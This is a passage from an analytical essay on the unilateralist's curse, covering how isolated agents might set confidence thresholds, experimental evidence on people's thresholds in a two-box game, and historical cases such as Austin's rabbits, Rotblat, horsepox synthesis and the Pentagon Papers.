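
She must also decide who gets an imaginary vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of the three agents who could act are in favour, while nearly all of the millions of people whom the initiative would affect are against it. They add that a vote among those able to act may be biased. Countries that considered geoengineering a bad idea may never have developed the means to do it, so most of the voters would be in favour. But they also see an argument for excluding a country that intends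 to go ahead whatever the result, since it would influence the others without accepting any limit on itself. An isolated agent has to settle these questions by herself, and she could easily choose the voters who agree with her.

A group can leave the decision to its tallest member without knowing anyone's opinions, but an agent who can't identify the others can't use this rule. She could use a lottery instead. If each of the fifteen scientists gave herself a one in fifteen chance of being the decision-maker, they would publish a harmful paper 22% of the time and fail to publish a beneficial one 46% of the time. The average error of 34% is worse than the 25% for a single designated scientist, mainly because nobody would be chosen more than a third of the time. It is also worse than the 30% they could achieve in equilibrium, and the lottery would still require them to know how many they were.

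A third rule is to defer to existing laws and customs if everyone doing so would eliminate the curse. One advantage for an isolated agent is that she can read a law or a journal's policy without telling anybody what she has found. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a group of scientific journals that began screening papers for potential misuse, after two studies that some people thought could help develop biological weapons. A scientist who submits her paper to such a journal hands part of the decision to people who see many similar cases.

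Someone setting a threshold needs to know whether the others are subject to the same rules. National laws may only move the problem to a higher level, since the country with the highest opinion of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Armstrong is more optimistic about international institutions. He thinks it very unlikely that a single city would begin geoengineering over the objections of the rest of the world. His reason is that countries are now used to negotiating over such matters, and negotiation makes them share what they know.

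She also needs to know what the institution exists to do. Armstrong observes that a market economy encourages entrepreneurs to pursue ideas that most people consider worthless and that usually are. Because of the curse, an individual founder may have reason to think she will probably fail, but society still benefits from having many people try. By contrast, he argues that scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those methods had developed for ordinary research problems, and nobody had reason to think they would work for a small chance of a disaster. Data on such disasters is also scarce, so experts have to rely on models whose estimates can differ widely. The agents' errors are then likely to be large, and a threshold based on experience with ordinary projects will be too low.

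## Experiments on how people set their thresholds

In experiments, people usually act too readily when others could take the same step, and they hardly raise their thresholds as the group grows. In the two-box game, their average threshold is about 76%, which is close to the best choice for a group of three but much too low for a group of fifty. People also dislike being the only one responsible for a bad result, which makes them more cautious, but mostly in small groups, where they need the extra caution least.

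### Professionals' choices and paid games

Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios. In others, members of the public played economic games. All the experiments put people in unilateralist situations where everybody had the same goal but different information.

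Scenarios and games each make up for a weakness in the other. Professionals who answer scenarios may face similar decisions at work, but a wrong answer has no consequences for them. Players in the games can win or lose a little money, though they usually lack that experience. The experimenter also knows the exact odds in a game, and so can compare the threshold people choose with the correct one.

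Across the experiments, people often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. This is how a naive agent behaves, and it produces the unilateralist's curse. But people also avoided being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. They usually still imposed too often, but avoiding sole responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could impose and they knew that the stakes were high.

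The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal yet. Lewis (2025) listed it as a working paper in his March 2025 CV. NYU Stern's *Faculty Research*, a list of recent and forthcoming publications from his department, includes several of his papers from 2025 and 2026 but not this one.

### Thresholds in the two-box game

Baldava's computer model of the two-box game, in which any player can impose box B on the group, includes a formula for the thresholds of people "deciding as usual". He based the formula on Lewis and colleagues' data. With three players and a reward of one cent, the average threshold is 75.8%. Each further player adds only 0.025 percentage points, and raising the reward to one dollar adds 4.4 points. Individual thresholds vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, cut off at 51% and 100%.

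As the group grows from three players to fifty, the average threshold rises by 1.2 points, while the shared optimal threshold rises by about 22. People make about a twentieth of the optimal adjustment. Even that small rise may be due to chance, because the answers vary so much that the average of a hundred people is uncertain by more than a point.

The next table applies the earlier formulas for the game to these thresholds, with a reward of one cent, and allows for the differences between players.

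| Players | People's average threshold | Shared optimal threshold | B opened when the reward is in A | Right box opened | Right box opened at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 21% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 76% | 82% | 32% | 80% | 86% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% | 54% | 73% | 89% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 97% | 51% | 96% |

People in this game are not naive agents. Five naive players would open the right box 62% of the time, so players with ordinary thresholds achieve about three-quarters of the possible improvement on that. In groups of ten they achieve a little over half of it, and in groups of fifty almost none. A group of fifty opens B nearly every time, whatever its members know, so it is right about half the time, because the reward is in B half the time.

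These results depend on Baldava's approximations, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the twenty-point gap in groups of fifty is far too large to come from rounding, and it is consistent with Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that people usually impose too often.

### A good average can hide a bad group

Groups of three do slightly worse than their average threshold would suggest. If all three players used a threshold of 76%, they would open the right box 82% of the time, about as often as players using the best threshold. Because their thresholds differ, they open it only 79% of the time. The player with the lowest threshold is the most likely to impose B, and in a typical group of three the lowest threshold is about 64%.

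The same effect is much stronger in large groups. About 12% of people in Baldava's model would impose B on a signal of less than 60%. A group of five has nearly an even chance of including at least one of them, and a group of fifty almost certainly does. A group of fifty also has about a three-in-four chance of including somebody whose threshold is at the very bottom of the scale and who will impose B on any signal that points to it.

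An average threshold therefore predicts a group's behavior poorly. Only about 7% of people in a group of fifty set their thresholds as high as they should. Even if half of the group did, the rest would still wrongly open B most of the time.

In groups of three, the average threshold was close to the optimum, but this is weak evidence that anyone had worked out what the other players' silence implied. Players had to name a threshold between 51% and 100%, so numbers picked at random would average 75.5%. That is almost exactly the average Baldava reports for these groups, and the spread would be nearly the same too. The choices can't have been entirely random, since people raised their thresholds when the reward was larger.

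An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the scale. If the weakest possible signal were 80% instead of just over 50%, someone who picked the middle would choose 90%, while someone who reasoned about the game would choose a threshold that depended on the number of players.

### The fear of being the only one to blame

Lewis and colleagues' second tendency fits the effect of the reward. A larger reward doesn't change the best threshold, because the ratio of loss to gain stays the same, but people demanded stronger signals when a dollar was at stake. A player who wrongly imposes B deprives the whole group of the reward, and she may mind this more when the reward is larger.

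For a group of fifty, the change is in the right direction but much too small, lowering the share of wrong openings from about 97% to 93%. For a group of three, it goes past the optimum. Wrong openings fall from 21% to 16%, but the group now misses 28% of rewards in B instead of 21%, and it opens the right box slightly less often. In this game, the fear of responsibility reduces over-imposing in small groups without making their decisions better overall.

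This fear would be weak in a large group, because a player who wrongly imposes B would probably not be the only one. If everyone else uses ordinary thresholds, the chance that she alone is responsible for the mistake is 86% in a group of three but only 3% in a group of fifty. If she hopes to share the blame, she has less reason to hold back as the group grows, although she should hold back more.

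However, fear of blame cannot explain the thresholds by itself. A player might be naive except that she counts a mistake as four times as bad if she alone is to blame. With the probabilities above, she would need a signal of about 78% in a group of three but only 52% in a group of fifty. Real players' thresholds barely changed with group size. Perhaps some players made a small allowance for group size, which cancelled out their weaker fear of blame in larger groups, or perhaps many stayed near the middle of the scale.

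Fear of blame also differs from the risk aversion that Saad recommends. An agent averse to bad outcomes cares how bad they are for the world, while an agent who fears sole responsibility also cares who else was involved. The second agent might go ahead with a dangerous plan once one colleague agreed to join her, even if the colleague had no new information. If many people could block a project, she might join the veto to avoid being the one who let it through.

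High stakes also can't be relied on to make large groups careful. Suppose, very speculatively, that every hundredfold increase in the reward added another 4.4 points to people's thresholds. The average in groups of fifty would reach the optimum at a reward of around ten million dollars. But groups of three playing for the same sum would have an average threshold of about 95% and miss most of the rewards in B, so people would still need to adjust their thresholds to the number of people able to act.

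### Whether people can reason from the decisive case

To find the best threshold, a player has to reason from the decisive case, in which all the others stay silent. Experiments on auctions and voting suggest that many people don't do this, even though the reasoning is short.

People can easily miss this, as a well-known puzzle shows. A company is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, who knows the exact figure. It is worth 50% more than that to a buyer. The buyer makes a single offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the company is worth to him.

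If the buyer offers 60 and the owner accepts, she loses 15 on average. The owner accepts only if the company is worth 60 or less to him, and in those cases it is worth 30 to him on average and 45 to her. A buyer who overlooks this would expect a profit of 15, because the company is worth 75 to her on average across all cases. She loses, on average, a quarter of the price on any positive offer the owner accepts, so her best offer is zero.

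The bidder in this puzzle doesn't need to guess what another person believes, because she would face exactly the same problem if a computer played the owner and followed the rule for accepting offers. If people still bid too much, the unpredictability of others can't be the reason. They must have failed to consider what it would mean for their offer to be accepted.

*Strategic Problems with Risky Prospects* (Sontuoso, Bicchieri and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments by Charness and Levin (2009) and by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2018) as evidence that people make poor choices even without opponents because they struggle to reason about hypothetical events. It also reports that Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2016) traced overbidding in auctions partly to this difficulty and partly to trouble calculating probabilities.

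A voting problem by Esponda and Vespa (2014) is the closest of these experiments to a unilateralist situation. Participants had to work out what it would imply if their own vote decided the result. The other voters were computers, so participants did not have to guess how real people might behave. Sontuoso and colleagues report that participants still made mistakes, mostly because they could not draw conclusions from hypothetical events.

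The two-box game requires similar reasoning. Suppose four computers all use the 82% threshold, and a fifth player has a signal that gives odds of 4.4 to 1 in favour of B. If she first saw that all four computers had stayed silent, she would only have to interpret their silence. If she had to choose before seeing what they did, she would also have to imagine that silence and notice that only this case mattered. The correct choice is the same either way, but Esponda and Vespa's result suggests that she is more likely to go wrong when she has to imagine the silence.

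When an isolated agent applies the theory, asking "what if nobody else would do this?" may have little effect on her judgement, because she still has to imagine the answer and give it weight. A record of what others have done may be more persuasive, but someone who has only just made a discovery has no such record, so she has to rely on hypothetical reasoning, the kind people find hardest.

### Evidence from juries

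In the laboratory juries of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many participants voted to convict against their own evidence when the verdict had to be unanimous. This looks like stronger evidence of strategic reasoning, but participants might also have voted this way because they wanted to go along with the others or had misunderstood the evidence. Varying the size of the group provides a better test. Strategic agents should ignore their own evidence more often as the group grows, as the scientists deciding whether to publish do in equilibrium. But someone who makes random mistakes would ignore it equally often in groups of any size.

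By that standard, ordinary players in the two-box game do badly, because their thresholds are almost the same whether the group has three members or fifty. But the two games differ in ways that could matter. A juror with evidence of innocence has only two choices, and she may easily see that one dissenting vote will override all the others. A player in the two-box game has to choose an exact number, and even if she realises she should be cautious, she may not know whether that means a threshold of 80% or 97%.

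People could therefore know which way to correct but not by how much. That would fit the results of the jury experiment and the two-box game better than the idea that they are all naive, although the two experiments were not designed to test it together.

### How information about others changes attitudes to risk

Sontuoso and colleagues' own experiment is relevant to Saad's third measure, greater aversion to risk. Each participant chose between a safe option, a mildly risky one and a very risky one, without knowing what the others would choose. The safe option always paid 0.75. If fewer than 40% of the group chose the very risky option, it paid 3, while the mildly risky one paid 0.5. If 40% or more did, a coin toss decided whether the very risky option paid 3 or lost 1.5, and whether the mildly risky one paid 0.5 or 1.

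They compare this with vaccination. People who take the very risky option are like those who skip a vaccine and hope that enough others will get it. If too many people skip it, there may be an epidemic. The safe option is like quarantine, which protects a person whatever others do.

In the first case, the very risky option is worth far more on average than the others, while in the second all three are worth 0.75. Someone who cared only about her average payoff would therefore never have a reason to prefer the safe option, and would choose the very risky one unless she was certain that too many others had chosen it. If she thought there was an 80% chance that too many had, the very risky option would be worth 1.2 on average, but it would give her a 40% chance of losing 1.5.

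Half of the design tested what happens when people learn a little about each other. One set of participants saw some of the choices made by a random sample of the group, and another set saw none. Everyone stated their beliefs about the whole group. On average, those who had seen some choices changed their beliefs reasonably, but they chose the safe option more often than people with the same beliefs who had seen none.

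Sontuoso and colleagues think the information made one part of the problem easier, so some people paid more attention to the remaining part, the coin toss. This is their interpretation of a difference between groups of people, and there may be other explanations. The payoffs were also private, and no participant could trigger the coin toss alone unless the group was very small or close to the 40% mark.

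Still, the result complicates the advice to be more risk-averse than usual, because it suggests that people have no fixed usual level of risk aversion, even within one simple game. An agent who has just heard a rumour about what another laboratory is doing might become more cautious without changing her opinion of the project. If she then added more caution because she had been told to be risk-averse, she would not know how much she had already applied.

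### Why real thresholds are harder to set

Players in the two-box game have nearly all the information that an isolated agent lacks. They know how many others can act, that the two boxes are equally likely to hold the reward, and that everyone wants the same thing. They also know that a signal of 80% is right 80% of the time. An agent outside the laboratory has to estimate how reliable her own signal is, and she may be overconfident.

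People who set thresholds badly under these conditions will probably not do better when they have to guess the numbers as well. But the game may exaggerate some mistakes. Few people have had to choose a number between 51 and 100 as the threshold for a decision, and with one cent at stake they have little reason to think hard about it. A scientist with a dangerous discovery might spend weeks on the question and read what others have written about it.

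Players also choose their thresholds before they see their signals, so they can't lower them because they like what they have found. A real agent usually has a promising idea before she asks how much confidence it requires. She may have spent years on the project and may gain a reputation from it, whereas nobody in the game has a reason to prefer box B.

The fear of sole responsibility may differ even more between the games and real decisions. A player who loses a dollar for a few strangers suffers minor embarrassment at worst. A doctor or an elected official could lose a career over a decision that went wrong, and might therefore be far more cautious than any player. However, some serious mistakes can never be traced to one person, and people often escape blame for failing to act. The scenario experiments cover these occupations, but people may not act as they say they would when their own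 jobs are at risk.

### What advice might achieve

The thresholds in Baldava's model come from people deciding as usual, so they cannot show how people would respond to Saad's advice to demand more confidence. But they can show what would happen if everyone followed the advice in a simple way, by raising their threshold by ten points, up to a maximum of 100%, regardless of group size.

| Players | Right box at ordinary thresholds | Right box with thresholds ten points higher | Right box at the optimum |
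|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 75% | 82% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 73% | 82% | 89% |
| 50 | 51% | 59% | 96% |

The advice would help groups of ten considerably but make little difference to groups of five. It would harm groups of three and leave groups of fifty far below what they could achieve. Telling people to be more careful is therefore not enough, because the people who most need a higher threshold need to raise it much more than the others.

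More precise advice could work better. If all fifty players were told the optimal threshold and used it, they would wrongly open B only about 6% of the time. If one player ignored the advice and kept an ordinary threshold, the figure would be about 12%. With five such players it would be 34%, and with twenty-five it would be 84%, so advice that persuaded only half of a group this large would have prevented few of its mistakes.

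According to Baldava, one of the main remedies Lewis and colleagues suggest is to limit how many people can impose an event. If only three of the fifty players could do so, and they kept their ordinary thresholds, the group would open the right box about 79% of the time instead of 51%, and nobody would have to reason about the decisive case. An isolated agent can't arrange this herself, but a laboratory or government that controls access to dangerous materials could do so before anyone has to decide.

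Any trial of advice to raise thresholds would have to count missed benefits as well as harmful actions. In groups of three, the ten-point increase would cut the share of wrong openings from 21% to 11%, but it would also raise the share of missed rewards in B from 21% to 39%. An experimenter who measured only wrong openings would call the increase a success.

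## Historical cases for and against acting alone

Higher thresholds would probably have changed fewer famous decisions than the models imply. Thomas Austin, who released wild rabbits in Australia in 1859, did not realise he was taking a serious risk, so he would have met almost any threshold. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, knew his evidence well and would probably have met a strict one. It is harder to say what the physicist Joseph Rotblat or the scientists who synthesised horsepox should have done, because that depends on how likely a disaster was.

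### A risk that Austin did not notice

Austin was a wealthy landowner in Victoria who wanted rabbits to hunt. Bostrom and colleagues cite him as someone whose unilateral action clearly turned out badly, and quote him as saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The only source their working paper gives for the remark is a 2007 magazine article, so he may never have said it.

Better evidence of his attitude comes from 1865, when he told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his estate. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that he offered the figure as proof of the English rabbit's "extraordinary fecundity". *How wild rabbits shaped the wide brown land* (Myrtle, 2017) describes a royal visit in 1867 at which the guests shot 1,000 rabbits in a day. Six years later, the novelist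 Anthony Trollope called rabbits a plague. They went on to spread by about 100 kilometres a year, and the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* puts their current cost to the economy at more than 200 million dollars a year.

Many people besides Austin released rabbits. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, collected nearly 300 records of the import, sale, transport and release of rabbits between 1788 and 1900, more than 90 of which predate Austin's release. Most mainland releases failed, which they attribute mainly to quolls, small native predators. Rabbit-Free Australia lists a few exceptions, including an estate in South Australia where rabbits arrived in 1857 or 1858.

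Austin therefore had no silent majority to learn from, and what others had done would have reassured him. Alves and colleagues report that at least 30% of the earlier importations, or about 27, led to releases into the wild, and none had caused a plague. Someone who knew only this could use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate a 1 in 29 chance that the next release would cause a plague. That would make him about 97% confident that it was safe, well above the 82% threshold that is best for five players in the two-box game.

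With those odds, he should have refused only if a plague would be more than 28 times as bad as the hunting was good. The plague was far worse than that, but he did not consider the possibility. A value threshold would not have stopped him either, because his estimate left out the main harm. Risk aversion would not have helped, because it gives extra weight only to bad outcomes the agent has in mind, and he had not thought of any.

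The record of safe releases was also misleading, because Austin's rabbits differed from those released earlier. Alves and colleagues analysed the genes of 187 rabbits and found that 57 of the 62 from mainland Australia belonged to a single group, which they trace to Austin's release. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, whereas his were partly wild and probably better suited to the country.

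He could have found warnings. Alves and colleagues mention a rabbit infestation in the Balearic Islands in Roman times, and a fifteenth-century settlement near Madeira that people abandoned after the offspring of a single pregnant rabbit overran the island. His plan wasn't secret, so he could have consulted anyone. But other settlers praised his efforts, and another landowner, Thomas Holt, also imported rabbits for sport, according to the Australian National University. Consulting people like them would probably have made him more confident. A rule requiring outside review before anyone released a fast-breeding animal might have worked better, because it would have applied whether or not he saw a danger.

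Austin's restraint might have achieved a lot or a little. If Alves and colleagues are right that one release caused the invasion, Australia might have escaped it for some time. But they also found a rabbit near Sydney whose ancestors came separately from Britain and were mostly wild. Peacock and Abbott think rabbits became established from several places, with Austin's estate as a major source. Even if each release had only a 1% chance of starting an invasion, ninety releases together would have had a 60% chance.

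### Rotblat and the danger of staying silent

Rotblat, unlike Austin, saw the danger immediately. Bostrom and colleagues describe how he noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms released more neutrons than it used up, which meant that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues in Britain.

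Bostrom and colleagues say that he thereby triggered the British bomb project on his own, which probably overstates his role. A French team had published measurements of the extra neutrons that spring, even though the physicist Leo Szilard had urged them to keep such results secret. The British project owed more to a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, which argued that a bomb would need far less uranium than most physicists had assumed. The French publication fits the unilateralist's curse better, because one team's decision to publish made it pointless for others to keep their results secret.

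Rotblat could not consult anyone without partly taking the step he was worried about, because asking a British physicist whether Britain should consider a bomb would give that physicist the idea. Still, speaking to a few trusted colleagues was a much smaller step than publishing.

Whether a higher confidence threshold would have stopped him depends on what he had to be confident about. If a German bomb with no Allied counterpart would have been ten times as bad as starting a British project needlessly, he should have spoken if he thought the chance of a German bomb was above 9%. If he had waited until he was 82% sure of the German threat, he would probably have stayed silent. But greater risk aversion could have made him speak sooner, since the worst outcome he feared might have followed from his silence.

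He left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, in late 1944. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he had come to believe he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. An agent who releases information needs to estimate how others will use it once the original reason for releasing it is gone. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure was a mistake.

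### Horsepox and the choice of journal

In 2018, a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The researchers hoped the work would lead to a better smallpox vaccine. Critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people before a vaccination campaign eradicated it.

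Other well-equipped laboratories could probably have done the same work. A 2002 paper on making poliovirus from chemicals, one of the studies that led journals to introduce the screening described earlier, had already made the general idea public. The horsepox paper therefore added practical detail and proof that the approach worked for a much larger virus. No other laboratory had published such a method, but that was only weak evidence against publishing one, because most had no particular reason to make horsepox.

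The team could consult others, and Evans described the work to an advisory committee of the World Health Organization before publication. But the virus already existed by then, so the committee could no longer advise on whether to make it. In 1974, American microbiologists consulted each other at a much earlier stage of their research. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, they agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause ended in February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the work.

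Two other journals reportedly rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. Whatever their reasons, an author who can keep submitting needs only one acceptance. If three journals each had an independent 20% chance of accepting a harmful paper, an author who tried all three would have a 49% chance of publishing it. Deferring to a journal protects against the curse only if the author treats a refusal on safety grounds as final.

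A confidence threshold would not have helped the team much. Suppose a disaster would do 100,000 times as much harm as the paper would do good. A scientist who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 should not publish, because the expected loss is ten times the benefit, but one who put it at 1 in a million should, because the expected loss is only a tenth of the benefit. Both are more than 99.9% sure that publication would do no harm. The decision depends on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well from experience. A value threshold would at least make the scientists try to estimate it, but their estimate could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

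### Ellsberg and his silent colleagues

Ellsberg was a military analyst with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of American decisions about Vietnam. He copied them and gave them to the *New York Times*, which began publishing them in June 1971. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most others with access did not think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would therefore have kept quiet, though a vote that included the public might have favored the leak.

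His colleagues' silence was weaker evidence against leaking than it seems. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends acting alone, points out that many of them had taken part in the conduct that the papers revealed. They also risked prison and the end of their careers. Suppose thirty other people had read the study, and each had a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a leak would do good. If fear stopped 95% of those in favour from acting, the silence of all thirty would reduce the odds that a leak was beneficial only from 3 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. If they had all felt free to act, their silence would have been overwhelming evidence against a leak.

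Ellsberg consulted some people before he went to the press, offering the study to members of Congress, including Senator William Fulbright. He also withheld the volumes on diplomatic negotiations to avoid disrupting efforts to end the war. An agent can sometimes meet a stricter threshold by leaving out the part of an initiative that could do the most damage.

He had worked on the study and spent well over a year trying to get it released, so a higher confidence threshold might have delayed him but probably would not have stopped him, whereas deferring to his colleagues would have. Under a high threshold, an agent with strong evidence can still act when everyone else disagrees, but a majority vote gives that evidence no more weight than someone else's vague impression.

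### The objection from progress

Ellsberg's case is part of a broader objection to the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not have been better off if people had always followed the principle, because much of what we now recognise as progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. In their working paper, they write that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they call embarrassing.

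*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives this concession more weight. The essay claims that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms in most areas, and that people already understand the dangers in exceptions such as weapons technology. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop an initiative should point to a specific harm. But this standard would have let Austin go ahead, since his neighbours saw no specific harm in what he was doing.

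The essay's examples of beneficial unilateralists are also less relevant than they look. Harriet Tubman helped enslaved people escape, and Oskar Schindler protected Jews from the Nazis. Their opponents did not share their aims, so these are not cases of the unilateralist's curse. Ignaz Semmelweis urged nineteenth-century doctors to wash their hands, an easy, reversible measure that would need little extra caution. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. He defied procedure by demanding more evidence before taking a step that could have led to nuclear war.

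Galileo may not have been in a unilateralist situation either. According to a note in the working paper, it is doubtful that many others could have done what he did, or that everyone involved cared only about the common good. These examples make a good case for defying a hostile authority or sharing strong evidence, but they are less useful for deciding whether to overrule well-meaning people who have evidence of their own.

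Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may mislead because people remember the successes better. They suggest that successful unilateral acts may have been rarer than failures but more extreme. This only partly supports their case, since a few great successes can outweigh many small failures. If one initiative gains 100 and fifty others each lose 1, acting alone fails 98% of the time but still does good overall.

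The working paper adds that humanity may have been lucky. Centuries of success do not rule this out, because the many decisions to pursue new knowledge may have amounted to a single large bet that science would be beneficial, and winning one bet does not show that the odds were good. If luck is the explanation, people should still raise their thresholds.

### When other pressures already hold people back

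Another possible explanation is that older pressures to conform offset the curse. If scholars deferred too much to authority, a tendency to act on the most optimistic estimate may have brought the number of initiatives closer to the best level. Raising thresholds further would then have made matters worse.

In the five-agent model, agents who raise their thresholds twice do hardly better than naive agents, who don't raise them at all. Suppose that fear of punishment already stops each agent from acting unless her estimate is above 1.13, the optimal shared threshold. The group's average result is then 0.33. If every agent then reads about the unilateralist's curse and adds another 1.13, the average falls to about 0.22, compared with 0.21 for naive agents. The the chance that the group undertakes an initiative worth +1 falls from 95% to 42%.

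*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such pressures persist, and lists conformity, loyalty to friends and groups, punishments ranging from execution to the loss of funding or promotion, and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. The fear of sole responsibility seen in experiments could be added. Bostrom and colleagues think the pressure to conform has probably weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and publishing first.

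Both could be right about different people. A biologist racing to publish has little to hold her back, while an official with secret documents may face prison for leaking them. Advice to raise thresholds is more likely to help the biologist. The official may already be too cautious, and she would need to work out how much of her reluctance came from fear before raising her threshold further. Fear also doesn't restrain people who don't expect to be punished, so a field can be too timid on the whole and still contain a few people who act too readily.

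### Where Armstrong expects the curse to matter

Armstrong would ask for extra caution under three conditions, which offer a way to decide which fields need it. The table applies these conditions to the four cases.

| Case | Small chance of extreme harm | Weak outside checks | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's rabbits | Yes, but he did not see it | Yes | No |
| Rotblat's disclosure | Yes, from speaking and from silence | Yes | Yes |
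| Horsepox synthesis | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Pentagon Papers | Probably not | No | No |

Armstrong's proposal does fairly well here because it calls for the least extra caution in Ellsberg's case, where acting alone is easiest to defend. The government sued the newspapers over the leak, and the Supreme Court let them continue publishing, so other people reviewed the decision before most of the material came out.

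However, the conditions are easier to recognise afterwards. In 1859, releasing rabbits must have looked like an ordinary activity with a long record of doing no harm. All three conditions were present in Rotblat's case, but we can't tell from them whether caution meant speaking or keeping quiet.

Armstrong also suggests that large technology companies should worry about the curse more than small ones. A large company can give a product to a huge number of people at once, and if the product becomes popular, governments may struggle to withdraw it even if it harms many others. Regulators can more easily deal with a small company's mistake. This makes sense for products that need a company to distribute them, but Austin needed only a couple of dozen rabbits because they multiplied and spread by themselves, as viruses and published information also can.

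### When one veto is enough

An agent who can stop a good initiative alone should raise her threshold for blocking it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Soviet Union repeatedly blocked new members in the Council's early years. The United States has blocked resolutions that criticised Israel, and defended one such veto in 2011 by saying the resolution would hinder peace talks.

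Suppose that all five members want the same outcome and each independently judges a resolution correctly 90% of the time. If each vetoes whenever it judges a resolution bad, the five will block a good resolution 41% of the time. A member's veto changes the outcome only if the other four are in favour. If good and bad resolutions are equally common, the odds in that case are 729 to 1 that the resolution is good, even after counting her own judgement against it. She should therefore almost never veto unless she knows something important that the others don't.

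Real vetoes often reflect national interests, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. When they do, the other members' support for a resolution is much weaker evidence that it serves the common good. But a diplomat can usually find out how the others intend to vote and ask them why, so she has less need to imagine the case where her own choice decides the outcome than a scientist who doesn't know whether anyone else has made the same discovery.

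Raising the threshold for blocking a joint project is also a good idea only if the project is good for people outside the group. The working paper describes a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by pulling out. If they all became slower to leave, the cartel would last longer and society would suffer. Ellsberg's colleagues could have seen official secrecy as a joint project that any one of them could spoil, and concluded that he should be slow to spoil it. But Ellsberg doubted that their cooperation benefited the public.

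### What a few cases can establish

A single case can show that something is possible. Austin's case shows that a confident person can pass every threshold because he has overlooked the main danger, and Ellsberg's is a plausible counterexample to the rule that people should defer to their peers. But famous cases, however many there are, can't show how often acting alone does harm, because they are famous partly for how they turned out.

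The distortion can be large. Suppose people take 1,000 far-reaching steps alone and 20 of them end in disaster. If historians write about half of the disasters but only 1% of the other steps, they will describe about ten of each. A reader would conclude that acting alone ends in disaster half the time, when the true figure is 2%. If historians preferred to write about triumphs, the reader would underestimate the risk instead.

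Peacock and Abbott's records are unusually helpful here because they include many releases that failed. They show that most releases of rabbits on the Australian mainland failed, whereas someone who knew only about Austin might think that a plague was inevitable. But the records cannot include people who considered importing rabbits and decided against it. To measure how often lone action does harm, and how many benefits people miss through caution, a researcher would have to list the opportunities before knowing how they turned out, including those that everyone passed up.
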